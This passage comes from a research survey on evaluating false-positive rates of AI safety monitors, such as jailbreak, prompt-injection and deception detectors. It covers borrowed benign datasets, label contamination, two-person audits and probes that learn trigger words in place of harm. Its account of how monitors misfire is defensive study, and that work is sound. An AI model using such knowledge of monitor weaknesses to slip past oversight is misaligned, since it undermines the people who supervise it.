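| Attacks | Fomin | Reference and test: Dolly (10,000), Enron (10,000), OpenOrca (9,997), 10k Prompts (9,924), SoftAge (1,000) | Presumed from source | Leave out one dataset at a time |
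| Attacks | Hazimeh and colleagues | Reference and calibration: Alpaca (512), WildJailbreak (512). Test: ARC-Challenge, MATH-500, MBPP (180 each). Stress test: XSTest (180) | Partly presumed from source | Check that ordinary tasks still work |
| Attacks | Shire and Kim | All jobs: Alpaca, Dolly and others, paraphrased (16,637) | Presumed from source | Fixed public benchmark |
| Attacks | Liu | Test: tool outputs (339 and 1,533), ordinary text (7,504) | Nobody inserted an attack | Matches what the detector reads |
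| Attacks | *LLMail-Inject* | Test: Enron (1,000) | Presumed from source | Closer to workplace email |
| Attacks | *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* | Reference: labelled public set. Test: collection of jailbreak and benign prompts (100) | Dataset's labels | Consistent with training data |
| Attacks | *CourtGuard* | Test: Qualifire. Stress test: NotInject | Dataset's labels | Include harmless trigger words |
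| Attacks | Xin and colleagues | Test: matched prompts (417) | Paired as harmless counterparts | Same topics as the attacks |
| Attacks | Kang and colleagues | Test: rewritten unsafe examples | Model told to follow the rule | Separate intent from topic |
| Monitoring | Kramár and colleagues | Reference, calibration and test: user traffic, Gemini training data. Stress test: requests resembling attacks | Traffic presumed, difficult cases labelled by experts | Avoid alarms on ordinary use |
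| Monitoring | Natarajan and colleagues | Choosing a probe: honest answers (75). Test: honest answers from ten datasets | Datasets' labels | Cover many kinds of deception |
| Monitoring | *Telling FIBS* | Test: honest answers to control questions | Judged honest | Contrast with lies |
| Monitoring | *AgentDecept* | Calibration: neutral turns | Judged neutral | Keep false alarms rare |

Alpaca appears in eight of the nineteen papers, counting the two that rely on MTK's bank. It appears in only two of the seven papers from the initial list, a share that may be closer to its real popularity. Most of the eight use it as reference data, so its peculiarities affect the scores whatever prompts the researchers test on.

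Dolly appears in five of the studies. Enron appears in three, counting Liu's, whose sample of ordinary text includes business emails from AESLC, a selection of Enron messages. Datasets with different names may therefore not be independent.

In eleven papers, at least some examples count as harmless only because of where they came from. Just four of these papers chose a source mainly because it resembled the inputs the system would receive in use. Tehabsim and colleagues used real users' prompts, Liu used tool outputs, the *LLMail-Inject* organisers used office email, and Kramár and colleagues used Google's own traffic.

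### What is in an instruction set

Researchers at Stanford University made the Alpaca dataset in 2023 to train Meta's LLaMA, which only continued text, to follow instructions. They showed an OpenAI model examples from 175 tasks written by people and had it write about 52,000 more, with answers. They asked for tasks in English, one or two sentences long, that a text-only model could complete. About 40% of the tasks come with a short input, such as a sentence to correct.

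Anyone who uses Alpaca as a stand-in for normal use assumes that people send one short, complete and tidy request, on the kind of subject a language model suggests when asked for a typical task. Alpaca has no conversations, so no prompt refers back to an earlier answer. It has no long documents, little code and hardly any text in languages other than English. It also has few of the delicate but legitimate questions that people bring to a chatbot, such as those about medication, abuse or a criminal charge.

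In the spring of 2023, more than 5,000 employees of Databricks, a software company, wrote the roughly 15,000 tasks and answers in Dolly so that companies could train commercial models without relying on text from OpenAI's models. The tasks include brainstorming, classification, summaries and general questions, such as how hardwood differs from softwood. Some come with a Wikipedia passage, which makes them longer than most Alpaca tasks. Nearly all of Dolly's tasks are in English, and none is a conversation.

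Using Dolly as a negative control means assuming that users ask the kinds of questions office workers make up when their employer wants examples. Few people writing for their employer would ask about their own symptoms or how a particular drug feels. The workers also had no problem of their own to solve, so they had no reason to paste in a broken program or complain that the last answer was wrong.

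Volunteers assembled OpenOrca, which is larger than Alpaca, in 2023 to imitate the training data of Microsoft's Orca model. Its questions come from the FLAN Collection, a set of older academic language-processing datasets rewritten as instructions, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers. A typical prompt might give a paragraph and ask whether a sentence follows from it, or ask a multiple-choice question. Prompts range from a line to several hundred words. They resemble comprehension exercises more than normal chatbot use, but they cover more lengths and formats than Alpaca's, so OpenOrca is useful as one benign set among several.

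### What is in a question-answering corpus

Natural Questions, which Google released in 2019, consists of real queries to its search engine. Google kept queries of at least eight words that several people had typed within a short period, selected those that looked like questions, and had annotators find the answers in Wikipedia. It intended the corpus for testing systems that read a page and extract an answer.

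The users were real, but they were typing into a search engine, in lower case and usually without a question mark, and they wanted a fact. The corpus also included only questions that several people had asked, which removed most private and unusual ones. Researchers who treat the corpus as normal chatbot use assume that people talk to a chatbot the way they searched the web in the 2010s.

OpenAI made SimpleQA in 2024 to measure how often models state false facts. It contains 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. Its writers kept a question only if at least one of several answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. The resulting questions are harmless but obscure, so using them to represent normal traffic assumes that users mostly ask for names, dates and numbers that few people know.

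TriviaQA (2017), which is not in the table, is a similar dataset. It has about 95,000 questions that quiz enthusiasts wrote for trivia websites, averaging about 14 words each. Quiz questions often put several clues in one sentence, which ordinary requests rarely do.

None of the three contains commands, programming tasks, conversations or documents supplied by the user. (Natural Questions and TriviaQA do come with documents, but these are for finding the answer, and a study that borrows only the questions leaves them behind.)

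### What is in the Enron emails

The Enron corpus contains about half a million messages from the accounts of roughly 150 people, many of them senior managers. American regulators published the emails in 2003 while investigating the company, and researchers then cleaned them and used them to study how to sort email automatically. The commonly used version has no attachments.

For detecting prompt injections, these emails have an advantage over any recent dataset. They date from around 2000, long before anyone had an AI assistant to attack, so they cannot contain deliberate injections. The same argument does not work for a detector of fraud or harassment, because the emails come from a company notorious for accounting fraud.

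Treating the corpus as normal use assumes that today's inbox looks like that of an American energy executive around 2000. The informal requests and untidy threads that the *LLMail-Inject* organisers valued are still common, but the corpus predates most of the automated email in today's inboxes, such as delivery notices, security codes and calendar invitations. These messages may well trigger an injection detector because they contain instructions to click, confirm or reply.

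The Enron emails are a much better negative control for an email assistant than for a general chatbot. Fomin's benchmark uses them as a benign source alongside Dolly and OpenOrca, although nobody wrote the emails as prompts. A low false-positive rate on them shows that the detector rarely flags benign email, but it is weak evidence of how the detector handles requests.

### How much an omission can matter

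A borrowed dataset gives the right false-positive rate if the same share of its scores lies above the threshold as in the target population, even if the two differ in other ways. If a detector's scores do not depend on language, for example, it does not matter that Alpaca is in English. But researchers seldom know in advance which differences affect the scores.

It is easy to calculate how bad the error could be. Suppose that a detector flags a share f of the borrowed prompts, and that a share w of the target traffic is of some kind that the borrowed set leaves out. Assume also that f is right for the rest of the traffic. The missing kind could have any rate from 0 to 100%, so the overall rate lies between

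(1 − w) × f and (1 − w) × f + w

If f is 1% on Alpaca and a fifth of the real traffic is long documents, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 20.8%. The true rate is unlikely to be near the top of that range. More Alpaca prompts would not narrow the range, but testing even a hundred long documents would narrow it a great deal.

### The case for borrowing

The strongest advantage of borrowing a dataset is that every team can use the same prompts. If two detectors screen the same 500 prompts at the same detection rate, the difference between their false-positive rates depends only on the prompts that just one of them flags, so the luck of drawing an easy or difficult sample largely cancels out. If each team used its own private data, nobody could tell whether a lower false-positive rate came from a better detector or easier prompts.

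Public data also let others check the work. Tehabsim and colleagues ran the published version of MTK and reproduced its score for every prompt. The release did not include the procedure for setting thresholds, so they had to approximate it with their own split of ToxicChat. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors, could match the published performance of an earlier deception probe only by following the released code, which differed from the written method. The probe's paper described a threshold that flagged 1% of calibration answers, but the code set it at the level that 1% of individual tokens exceeded.

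Privacy is another good reason to borrow data. People tell chatbots about their health, their work and their families, and removing names does not always make a conversation anonymous. Kramár and colleagues could describe Google's traffic but could hardly publish it. An academic group without access to such traffic has to borrow data to run any test.

Finally, some claims need very little evidence. If a detector flagged half of all ordinary prompts, the chance of 20 random ones all passing would be about one in a million. A few dozen Alpaca prompts are therefore enough to rule out a detector that flags nearly all similar prompts, and collecting private chat logs for this would be wasteful. The refusal check in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* is similarly modest, since it needs only prompts that a model would normally answer.

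### Comparison or absolute rate

Shared prompts and repeatable tests let researchers compare detectors, but they don't support claims about absolute rates, because the prompts may not be representative. Reusing datasets from earlier studies also helps readers compare new results with old ones, provided that the sample, the formatting and the method for setting the threshold are the same. However, it can keep an unrepresentative dataset in use for years.

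Even a comparison between detectors applies only to the mix of prompts tested. Suppose detector A flags 1% of benign trivia questions and 10% of benign emails, while detector B flags 2% and 4%. On a dataset that is nine-tenths trivia and one-tenth email, A does better, flagging 1.9% of prompts to B's 2.2%. On traffic that is half trivia and half email, B does better, flagging 3.0% to A's 5.5%. A borrowed dataset ranks the detectors correctly for the target population only if their relative performance doesn't depend much on the mix, or if one of them is better on every kind of prompt.

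Fair comparison also requires that no detector was trained on the test data. This is hard to guarantee with public datasets, since any developer can train on them. Liu could audit only two of the 15 detectors for overlap, because the rest came with too little information about their training data. One of the two, PIGuard, had been trained on 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA, an injection benchmark that Liu also used as a test set. Shire and Kim tried to prevent overlap within their own benchmark by keeping related prompts on the same side of the train-test split, but that cannot control what outside detectors have already been trained on.

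Privacy explains why researchers lack a better sample, but it doesn't show that the substitute resembles the missing data. Privacy is also a weak excuse for a company that has the logs, because the company can publish a rate without publishing any conversations, as Anthropic did. An outside group could ask such a company to run the group's detector on the logs and report only the totals.

An absolute rate needs a different justification, that the borrowed examples resemble the target population in whatever affects the scores. Liu makes such an argument for the tool outputs, as do the *LLMail-Inject* organisers for Enron, and readers can dispute it. Shire and Kim instead state that their difficult prompts are for revealing false alarms and "not to estimate deployment false-positive rates". A study that has only Alpaca could be just as explicit and report its result as the false-positive rate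 on Alpaca.

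## Checking that the borrowed examples are harmless

Even a modest claim about the false-positive rate on one dataset assumes that everything in the dataset is harmless. This is probably true of trivia questions. It is less likely to hold for chat logs, because some people typed abuse, pornography or attempts to break the model.

### Where the chat logs come from

*ToxicChat* is small, but it is the most carefully labelled of the three logs that researchers borrow most readily. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) sampled prompts that people had sent to a public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, during two weeks in spring 2023. They kept only the first prompt of each conversation and dropped nearly everything that was not in English. Four researchers labelled prompts as toxic or non-toxic, using a definition from earlier work on offensive social media posts, and gave jailbreaks an extra label.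 They found that 7.10% of the prompts were toxic and 1.75% were jailbreaks.

Lin and colleagues labelled 5,634 of the 10,166 prompts in the final set by hand. To save work, they accepted the rest as non-toxic because an automatic toxicity scorer, the Perspective API, gave them low scores. In a trial on prompts already labelled by hand, this method missed one of the 48 toxic prompts. At that rate, about 0.2% of the automatically cleared prompts would be toxic, but the trial was small enough that the true share could be above 1%.

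*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from the same demo and from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models. Visitors did not need an account. The researchers ran OpenAI's moderation filter on every message and kept the unsafe conversations so that others could study them. The filter flagged at least one message in 54,427 conversations, or 5.4%. The researchers expected the true share to be higher because they had found many harmful conversations that the filter missed. The five categories they report are sexual content, harassment, violence, hate and self-harm. None of these is fraud or malware, so a request for a phishing email could easily pass.

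The share also depends on which model people were talking to. The filter flagged user messages in 3.2% of conversations with Vicuna-13B, the site's default model, 5.0% of those with GPT-4 and 22.8% of those with Vicuna-33B. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems* (2026) describes the log as a record of evaluation sessions, which "front-load adversarial and explicit prompts". A study that borrows only the opening prompts may therefore get a higher proportion of these than the log as a whole contains.

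The WildChat team offered the public free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. Ai2, the research institute that hosts the project's site, warns that the users were mostly developers or people connected to the IT sector, and that anonymity may have encouraged toxic use. The August 2025 release, *WildChat-4.8M-Full*, contains 4,743,336 conversations. All its toxicity labels are automatic. A conversation counts as toxic if either OpenAI's filter or Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, flags any message in it, including ChatGPT's answers. For most purposes, the team recommends a non-toxic version, *WildChat-4.8M*, which contains 3,199,860 conversations, about a third fewer than the full release.

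WildChat's third and ToxicChat's 7% measure different things, so the gap does not show that WildChat's users were several times more toxic than Vicuna's. ToxicChat's figure is a share of single prompts, mostly judged by hand, while WildChat's is a share of whole conversations, and two classifiers have more chances to flag something in a long conversation.

The automatic labels can also miss most toxic prompts. When Lin and colleagues tested OpenAI's 2023 filter on ToxicChat, it caught 11.7% of the toxic prompts and 10.5% of the jailbreaks. Deleting everything the filter flagged would have reduced the toxic share of the dataset only from 7.1% to about 6.3%. OpenAI has since updated the filter, but the labels in LMSYS-Chat-1M date from 2023.

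### Harmful items in instruction and preference data

Instruction sets are probably safer. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) searched Alpaca's 52,000 examples for sensitive phrases and removed 1,902 that were "safety-related", or 3.7%. A phrase search matches sensitive topics whether or not the example is harmful, so the result is more useful as a list of examples to check than as an estimate of contamination. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) ran Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, on the instruction data for LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. It flagged 247 examples. Part of that data came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, so it had some of the same problems as a chat log.

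Preference datasets are much riskier to borrow from. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, and the one they prefer is labelled "chosen". *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini judged 6.6% of the chosen answers unsafe in Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 82.2% in PKU-SafeRLHF. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the label marks the safer of two answers, and often both are unsafe. GPT-4o-mini may have been too strict, but even if half of its "unsafe" verdicts were wrong, about two fifths of the chosen answers would be harmful. Researchers who used them as negative controls for an output filter would mostly be measuring how often it catches harmful answers.

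Some labels are wrong. *The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs* (2023) reproduces a harmful example that annotators marked as harmless in Anthropic's published red-teaming data, a collection of people's attempts to make a model misbehave.

### How contamination changes the rate

Suppose that a share c of a supposedly benign set is harmful. The detector flags harmless prompts at its FPR and harmful ones at its TPR, so the share of the whole set that it flags is

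q = (1 − c) × FPR + c × TPR

A researcher who doesn't know about the contamination reports q as the false-positive rate. Solving for the true rate gives

FPR = (q − c × TPR) / (1 − c)

Take a detector that flags q = 2% of a set in which c = 1% of the prompts are harmful, and suppose that it catches 90% of those. Then

FPR = (0.02 − 0.01 × 0.9) / 0.99 ≈ 1.1%

Suppose a borrowed set of 10,000 prompts is assumed to be harmless but contains 100 harmful ones. A detector flags 200 prompts, including 90 of the harmful ones. Counting all 200 flags as false alarms gives a false positive rate of 2%, even though 45% of those flags are correct. The actual rate is 110 out of 9,900 harmless prompts, or about 1.1%, so mislabeling 1% of the prompts nearly doubles the reported rate.

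With a true FPR of 20%, the same contamination would raise q only to 20.7%. As with flag rates in production, contamination matters most when false alarms are rare, and a 99% clean set may not be clean enough in that case.

Shire and Kim write that mislabelled items in a benign set can only inflate the measured false positive rate. This holds if the detector flags harmful prompts more often than harmless ones, which is usually but not always true. On Llama-3, the jailbreak detector MTK caught 0.2% of SAA attacks but flagged 3.2% of benign ToxicChat prompts. If SAA attacks made up a tenth of the benign set, MTK's measured false positive rate would fall to 2.9%. The TPR in the formula is the rate for the particular harmful prompts in the set, so a figure from a standard attack benchmark may be far off.

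Contamination has a different effect when the set is used for calibration. Suppose researchers set the threshold to flag 1% of the set, aiming for a 1% false-positive rate. If 1% of the prompts are actually harmful and 90% of those score above the threshold, harmless prompts account for only a tenth of the alarms, so the true false-positive rate is about 0.1%. The threshold is then much higher than the researchers intended, and the detector will miss attacks it could have caught at a true rate of 1%.

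### What a filter removes along with the harm

Running another safety classifier on the dataset and deleting everything it flags removes some of the harmful examples, but also removes harmless prompts that look a little suspicious, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses or a scene in a crime novel. The detector under test is most likely to flag these prompts by mistake, so deleting them makes the measured false positive rate too low.

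Write g for the share of the harmless prompts that the filter deletes. By the mixture formula, the true rate is

FPR = (1 − g) × FPR_kept + g × FPR_deleted

and the researcher sees only FPR_kept. WildChat's recommended version leaves out about a third of the conversations. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of those were harmless and that everything left is harmless too. The missing conversations would then make up about 19% of the harmless total. If a detector flagged 1% of the remaining conversations and 10% of the missing ones, its true FPR would be about 2.7%, while the researcher would report 1%.

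The size of the error depends on how similar the filter and the detector are. If their mistakes are unrelated, FPR_deleted is close to FPR_kept and the error is small. If they share training data or both react to words like "kill" and "bomb", the filter removes the harmless prompts that the detector would typically flag by mistake. If the filter is the detector itself, the measured false-positive rate is zero.

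Switching to a filter that misses fewer toxic prompts may mean deleting more harmless ones. In Lin and colleagues' tests, 84.3% of the prompts that OpenAI's filter flagged were toxic, so it would have deleted few harmless prompts, but it missed most of the toxic ones. HateBERT, a classifier trained on abusive online comments, caught 77.3% of the toxic prompts, but only 6.3% of the prompts it flagged were toxic. Using it to clean ToxicChat would have removed nearly nine tenths of the collection.

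Contamination and filtering usually push the measured false-alarm rate in opposite directions, and a set cleaned by one automatic classifier can easily suffer from both. Assuming that they cancel would be a mistake. Tehabsim and colleagues found that their detectors' false-alarm rates on WildChat were well above target. As a sensible precaution, they removed the prompts that contained explicit jailbreak markers. The rates hardly changed, so a handful of blatant attacks was not the cause, but harmful prompts without such markers could still have contributed.

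### Harmless according to which policy

Some label disputes come from differences in policy rather than errors. For example, a user might ask a chatbot to write a leaflet urging the neighbours to vote for a particular candidate for mayor. None of the five categories that Zheng and colleagues report covers political campaigning, so this prompt would count as harmless in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Anthropic's usage policy in 2024 forbade such requests. A monitor that enforced that policy would be right to flag the prompt, but anyone who tested the monitor on LMSYS-Chat-1M would count the flag as a false alarm.

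A dataset's filter can also flag conversations that the service being tested allows. OpenAI's filter marked sexual content in 62% of the flagged LMSYS conversations. For a service that lets adults write erotic fiction, many of these would belong in the benign set. A researcher who discarded them would not learn how often the service's own filter interrupted its ordinary customers.

*PolyGuard* (2025) describes a multilingual moderation tool and is unrelated to Kang and colleagues' similarly named benchmark. It reports that two of its test collections, made to provoke unsafe answers, contained a few innocuous prompts. It therefore used GPT-4o to label the prompts twice, once with the instructions of Llama Guard 3 and once with those of another safety classifier, Aegis, and kept both sets of labels. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combined parts of nine safety datasets and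 used three language models to relabel everything under one new policy, because mapping the old labels onto it would have introduced too much noise. Researchers who pool benign examples from several sources without relabeling them are mixing several definitions of harmless.

How strict a policy is matters as much as what it covers. Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 answers that an automated judge had counted as harmful and found that only 3 met a stricter standard requiring the harm to be actionable. The labels in a benign set therefore need to be based on a written policy, preferably the one the detector is meant to enforce.

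### An audit by two people

Reading a few hundred prompts is usually enough to find out whether labels are a serious problem. A workable procedure has four steps.

1. Write down the policy, with examples near the boundary, and allow three labels: harmless, harmful and unclear.
2. Run the detector at its final threshold. Take every prompt it flagged, or a random sample if there are thousands, and add a random sample of the prompts it did not flag. Shuffle them together and remove the scores and the original labels.
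3. Have two people label the prompts independently, and report how often they agreed before they discussed any disagreements.
4. Recompute the false-positive rate with the new labels.

For the last step, suppose that the detector flagged A of N prompts and that the annotators judged a of those A to be harmful. In the sample of unflagged prompts they found a harmful share u, so there are about H = u × (N − A) harmful prompts among all the unflagged ones. The corrected rate is

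FPR = (A − a) / (N − a − H)

In the earlier set of 10,000 prompts, 90 of the 200 alarms are correct. The annotators read all 200 flagged prompts and a sample of 500 unflagged ones, and find nothing harmful in the sample. The corrected false-alarm rate is therefore 110 false alarms out of 9,910 harmless prompts, or 1.11%. Up to about 0.6% of the unflagged prompts, or 59 prompts, could still be harmful, but that would raise the rate only to 1.12%.

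The sample of unflagged prompts therefore hardly affects the false-positive rate when contamination is low, but it is still useful. Without it, annotators would know that every prompt they see was flagged, and they may start to see harm where there is none. The sample also puts an upper limit on how many harmful prompts the detector could have missed. In the example, missing those 59 prompts would mean that the detector caught 60% of the harmful prompts in the set instead of all of them.

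If the annotators cannot settle some of the alarms, it is best to compute the false-alarm rate twice, once with the unclear prompts counted as false alarms and once without them. If 30 of the 110 false alarms are unclear, the rate lies between about 0.8% and 1.1%.

Raw agreement is a poor measure of how well two annotators agree when nearly everything is harmless, because two people who label almost every prompt harmless will agree most of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

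κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. In ToxicChat's trial the annotators agreed 96.11% of the time, and 7.22% of the prompts were toxic. Two people who each marked a random 7.22% as toxic would agree on 86.6%. If the published figure is an average over pairs of annotators, κ is about 0.71, which is respectable but much less impressive than 96%.

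Shire and Kim carried out a similar audit on 200 of their difficult benign prompts. The first author judged 3 of them not clearly benign. A second annotator, who saw neither the first labels nor any detector's output, agreed on 199 of the 200, for a κ of 0.85. They treat the single disagreement as a label-error rate of 0.5%, but this misses labels that both annotators considered wrong. A κ of 0.85 is only possible here if the second annotator rejected the same three prompts and one more, so 1.5% to 2% is a better estimate. The difference matters little for the difficult prompts, since their detectors flagged around a third or more of them. But a similar error rate among the ordinary benign prompts in the same benchmark could account for all of the 1.2% that their best detector flagged. Shire and Kim acknowledge that they accepted the original labels for those prompts without a comparable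 audit.

Reviewing only a detector's apparent errors cannot reveal false alarms on harmless examples that were mislabeled as harmful. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an open safety classifier, reviewed the classifier's remaining failures on public benchmarks and concluded that most of the harmful prompts it seemed to have missed were mislabeled. That may be true, but if a benchmark labels some harmless prompts as harmful, the classifier probably flagged some of those too, and each of these false alarms counts as a success until someone reads the prompt.

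### What Anthropic found by examining its alarms

An audit also shows what kind of prompt causes the false alarms, which the rate alone does not. Anthropic had an early example in December 2024 with Clio, a system for studying conversations without having staff read them. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details, an algorithm groups similar summaries into clusters, and the model gives each cluster a title and description (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024).

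To check Anthropic's safety classifiers, the researchers took a random sample of Claude.ai conversations and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. They then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation between the two was 0.71. Clusters with many flags but low ratings were likely false positives.

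Several of these would have been hard to guess. The classifiers often flagged requests for help with a résumé or job application, possibly because résumés are full of personal details and Anthropic's policy forbids using Claude to track or target people. They also flagged programming questions that touched on security or networking, conversations about choosing a profile picture, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, which list weapons, attacks and damage in a terse format.

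Hardly anyone writing difficult benign prompts would think to ask about a paladin's armour class. Alpaca and Dolly are also unlikely to contain many such prompts, so a low rate on those datasets would not have revealed the problem. Once developers know about a cluster like this, they can add a few hundred examples of it to the benign set and measure its rate separately.

Clio's method falls short of the two-person audit in one respect, because Tamkin and colleagues treated the model's ratings as the truth. A prompt that misled both Claude and the classifiers would therefore not have counted as a false positive. Clio also finds only patterns that recur across many conversations. It is cheap, at an estimated $49 for 100,000 conversations, and suits a company that does not want its staff reading private chats. Researchers who borrow a public log don't have that privacy constraint, and they could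 read all 27 flagged prompts from the 500 in the ToxicChat sample in an afternoon.

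## Testing whether a detector has learned the dataset's topic or style

A dataset can have perfect labels and still give a misleading false-positive rate. Suppose a study takes all its harmful prompts from AdvBench and all its harmless ones from Alpaca. Anything that distinguishes the two datasets then also predicts the label. This could be the subject matter, since AdvBench has more prompts about bombs and Alpaca has more about recipes, or it could be a recurring phrase, the usual prompt length or a quirk of formatting. A detector trained on these prompts will use whichever difference separates them most easily, which may not be harm.

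Researchers call such a giveaway a shortcut. Testing the detector on fresh prompts from the same two datasets will not expose it, because the shortcut works on those too. The false-positive rate on unused Alpaca prompts will be close to zero, and on any other harmless dataset it will depend on which of the two training sets the new prompts happen to resemble. (A lie detector can go wrong in the same way if its honest and dishonest answers come from different sources.)

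Fomin's benchmark of 18 datasets shows how much a detector could gain by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin merged two closely related datasets, leaving 17. Six contain only malicious prompts, five contain only benign ones, and six contain both. A classifier that knew only a prompt's source dataset would be right about 90% of the time if it guessed the more common label in that dataset. If it instead scored each prompt by the share of malicious prompts in its source dataset, its AUROC would be about 0.97. Both figures follow from the published dataset sizes and proportions.

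### Word counts do almost as well as probes

Wang and colleagues suspected that shortcuts explained the success of many probes. They used seven harmful datasets and four benign ones, with up to 500 prompts from each. For each pair of harmful and benign datasets, they ran the prompts through an open language model, recorded its activations at the last token, and trained a simple classifier on 80% of the activations. The classifier's accuracy on the remaining 20% was consistently above 98%.

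They then repeated the exercise with naive Bayes, a much older method that doesn't involve a language model. It counts how often each word or short run of words occurs in the harmful and the harmless training prompts, and classifies a new prompt by adding up the evidence from its words. Accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was above 95% for most pairings.

This means that an accuracy of 98% on one of these pairings is no evidence that the probes were doing anything more sophisticated than counting words. They may have been, since two methods can reach the same answers in different ways.

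Taking harmful and harmless prompts from the same dataset doesn't necessarily stop a detector from relying on topic or style. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained a words-only classifier on each of 14 public safety datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, and its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. This may be partly because of how people write harmful examples. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that safety datasets contain unusually many words with obvious negative connotations, such as "steal", and are more repetitive than a same-sized sample of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. People with harmful aims do use such words, but probably less often than the datasets suggest.

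Probes can still do fairly well when a prompt's words reveal little about whether it is harmful. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained and tested probes on XSTest, whose harmless and harmful prompts share the same alarming words. On prompts of a type not seen in training, the best text-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.728, while probes on four language models scored between 0.878 and 0.931. When Tsatsos applied the same probes to prompts from OR-Bench, their lead over the text-only classifier shrank in three of the four models, to 0.03 in one of them. Probes can therefore detect something beyond vocabulary, but how much varies with the test set.

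### Probes trained on Alpaca and tested on Dolly

Wang and colleagues also tested probes on datasets not used in training. The benign training data always came from Alpaca, and the harmful training data came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, two collections of prompts that models should refuse. The table gives the range across seven language models.

| Harmful training set | Harmless Dolly prompts flagged | HarmBench attacks caught | AdvBench attacks caught |
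|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 12.4–20.8% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 4.8–11.0% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

The same probes were at least 98.8% accurate on prompts from their own training datasets, so they cannot have flagged more than two or three per cent of Alpaca. Their false-positive rate on Dolly was several times higher, even though Dolly is about as similar to Alpaca as a borrowed dataset can be.

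The harmful training data also affected the false-positive rate. All the probes were trained with Alpaca as the benign set, but each of the seven trained with BeaverTailsEval as the harmful set flagged more of Dolly than any of the seven trained with ForbiddenQuestions. A paper that names only its benign dataset therefore omits part of what determined its false-positive rate.

A misplaced threshold cannot fully explain the low accuracy that Wang and colleagues report. They measure accuracy at the classifier's default threshold, so it can collapse when all the scores shift together, even if harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones. But in six of the seven models, the probe trained with ForbiddenQuestions flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench prompts, which such a shift alone would not produce.

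One possible explanation is grammar. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, whereas Alpaca is full of commands such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". A probe trained on these two could do well by treating questions as harmful and commands as harmless. It would miss most of AdvBench, which also consists of commands, and would wrongly flag Dolly's many ordinary questions. The results fit this explanation, but nobody has tested it.

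### Harmless prompts in a harmful form

To find out what the probes were responding to, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same grammar and length. For instance, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained probes to distinguish the original harmful prompts from Alpaca or Dolly, then tested them on the rewritten versions. A detector of harm should have flagged almost none of these, but the probes flagged between 63% and 92%.

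The choice of benign training set made little difference to the false alarm rate. Using Dolly instead of Alpaca reduced the rate in 11 of 12 comparisons, mostly by a few percentage points. Neither dataset contains many harmless prompts phrased like AdvBench's, so a probe trained on either could not learn that this phrasing does not indicate harm.

In a further step, GPT-4o paraphrased the rewritten prompts, keeping their harmless meaning but changing the sentence structure. Most of the false alarms disappeared.

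| Language model | AdvBench, rewritten | AdvBench, rewritten and paraphrased | HarmBench, rewritten | HarmBench, rewritten and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 75.6% | 17.3% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4% | 4.0% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.6% | 0.2% | 63.5% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had mainly learned trigger words and "instructional patterns", meaning the way harmful requests are phrased. When the researchers asked the language models whether a prompt was malicious, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time, which suggests that the information was available and the probes had failed to use it. But this comparison covered only the original datasets, and it would be more convincing if the models had also identified the rewritten prompts as harmless.

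### What the rewriting may have added

GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that sounded or looked like the dangerous words. One example in the instructions changes "launder money" to "lauder clothes". A probe trained on Alpaca's fluent English might flag a prompt like this because the wording is unnatural. Language models also split words into pieces, so the replacement may share a piece with the original, and "lauder" could produce some of the same activations as "launder". Either effect would add false alarms unrelated to instructional phrasing.

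The paraphrasing step is inconclusive because it changed several things at once. GPT-4o was told to produce text that made sense and flowed naturally, so it probably fixed the odd wording as well as the sentence structure. The paraphrasing also put every prompt in GPT-4o's style. When the benign training set is Alpaca, which an earlier OpenAI model wrote, the paraphrases may have stopped causing alarms partly because they had come to resemble Alpaca.

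Two further experiments would separate these explanations. The first is to swap words in Alpaca prompts in the same way and see whether the probes start to flag them. If they do, the odd wording is at least partly responsible for the flags. The second is to paraphrase the original harmful prompts while keeping them harmful. If the probes miss the paraphrases, this would confirm that phrasing or style triggered the flags. The main conclusion will probably hold, since odd wording alone seems unlikely to explain rates of 63% to 92%, but those rates may overstate how often the probes would flag natural prompts of the same form.

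*Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) pairs AdvBench prompts with harmless versions written by a language model. In one pair, a request for instructions for making "a bomb or other explosive device" becomes a request for "a cake or other dessert device". Other pairs keep the subject and change the purpose, for example by replacing "exploit vulnerabilities" with "identify vulnerabilities". A detector that only recognizes dangerous topics would do well on pairs that change the subject and badly on pairs that keep it, so an average score over both kinds is hard to interpret.

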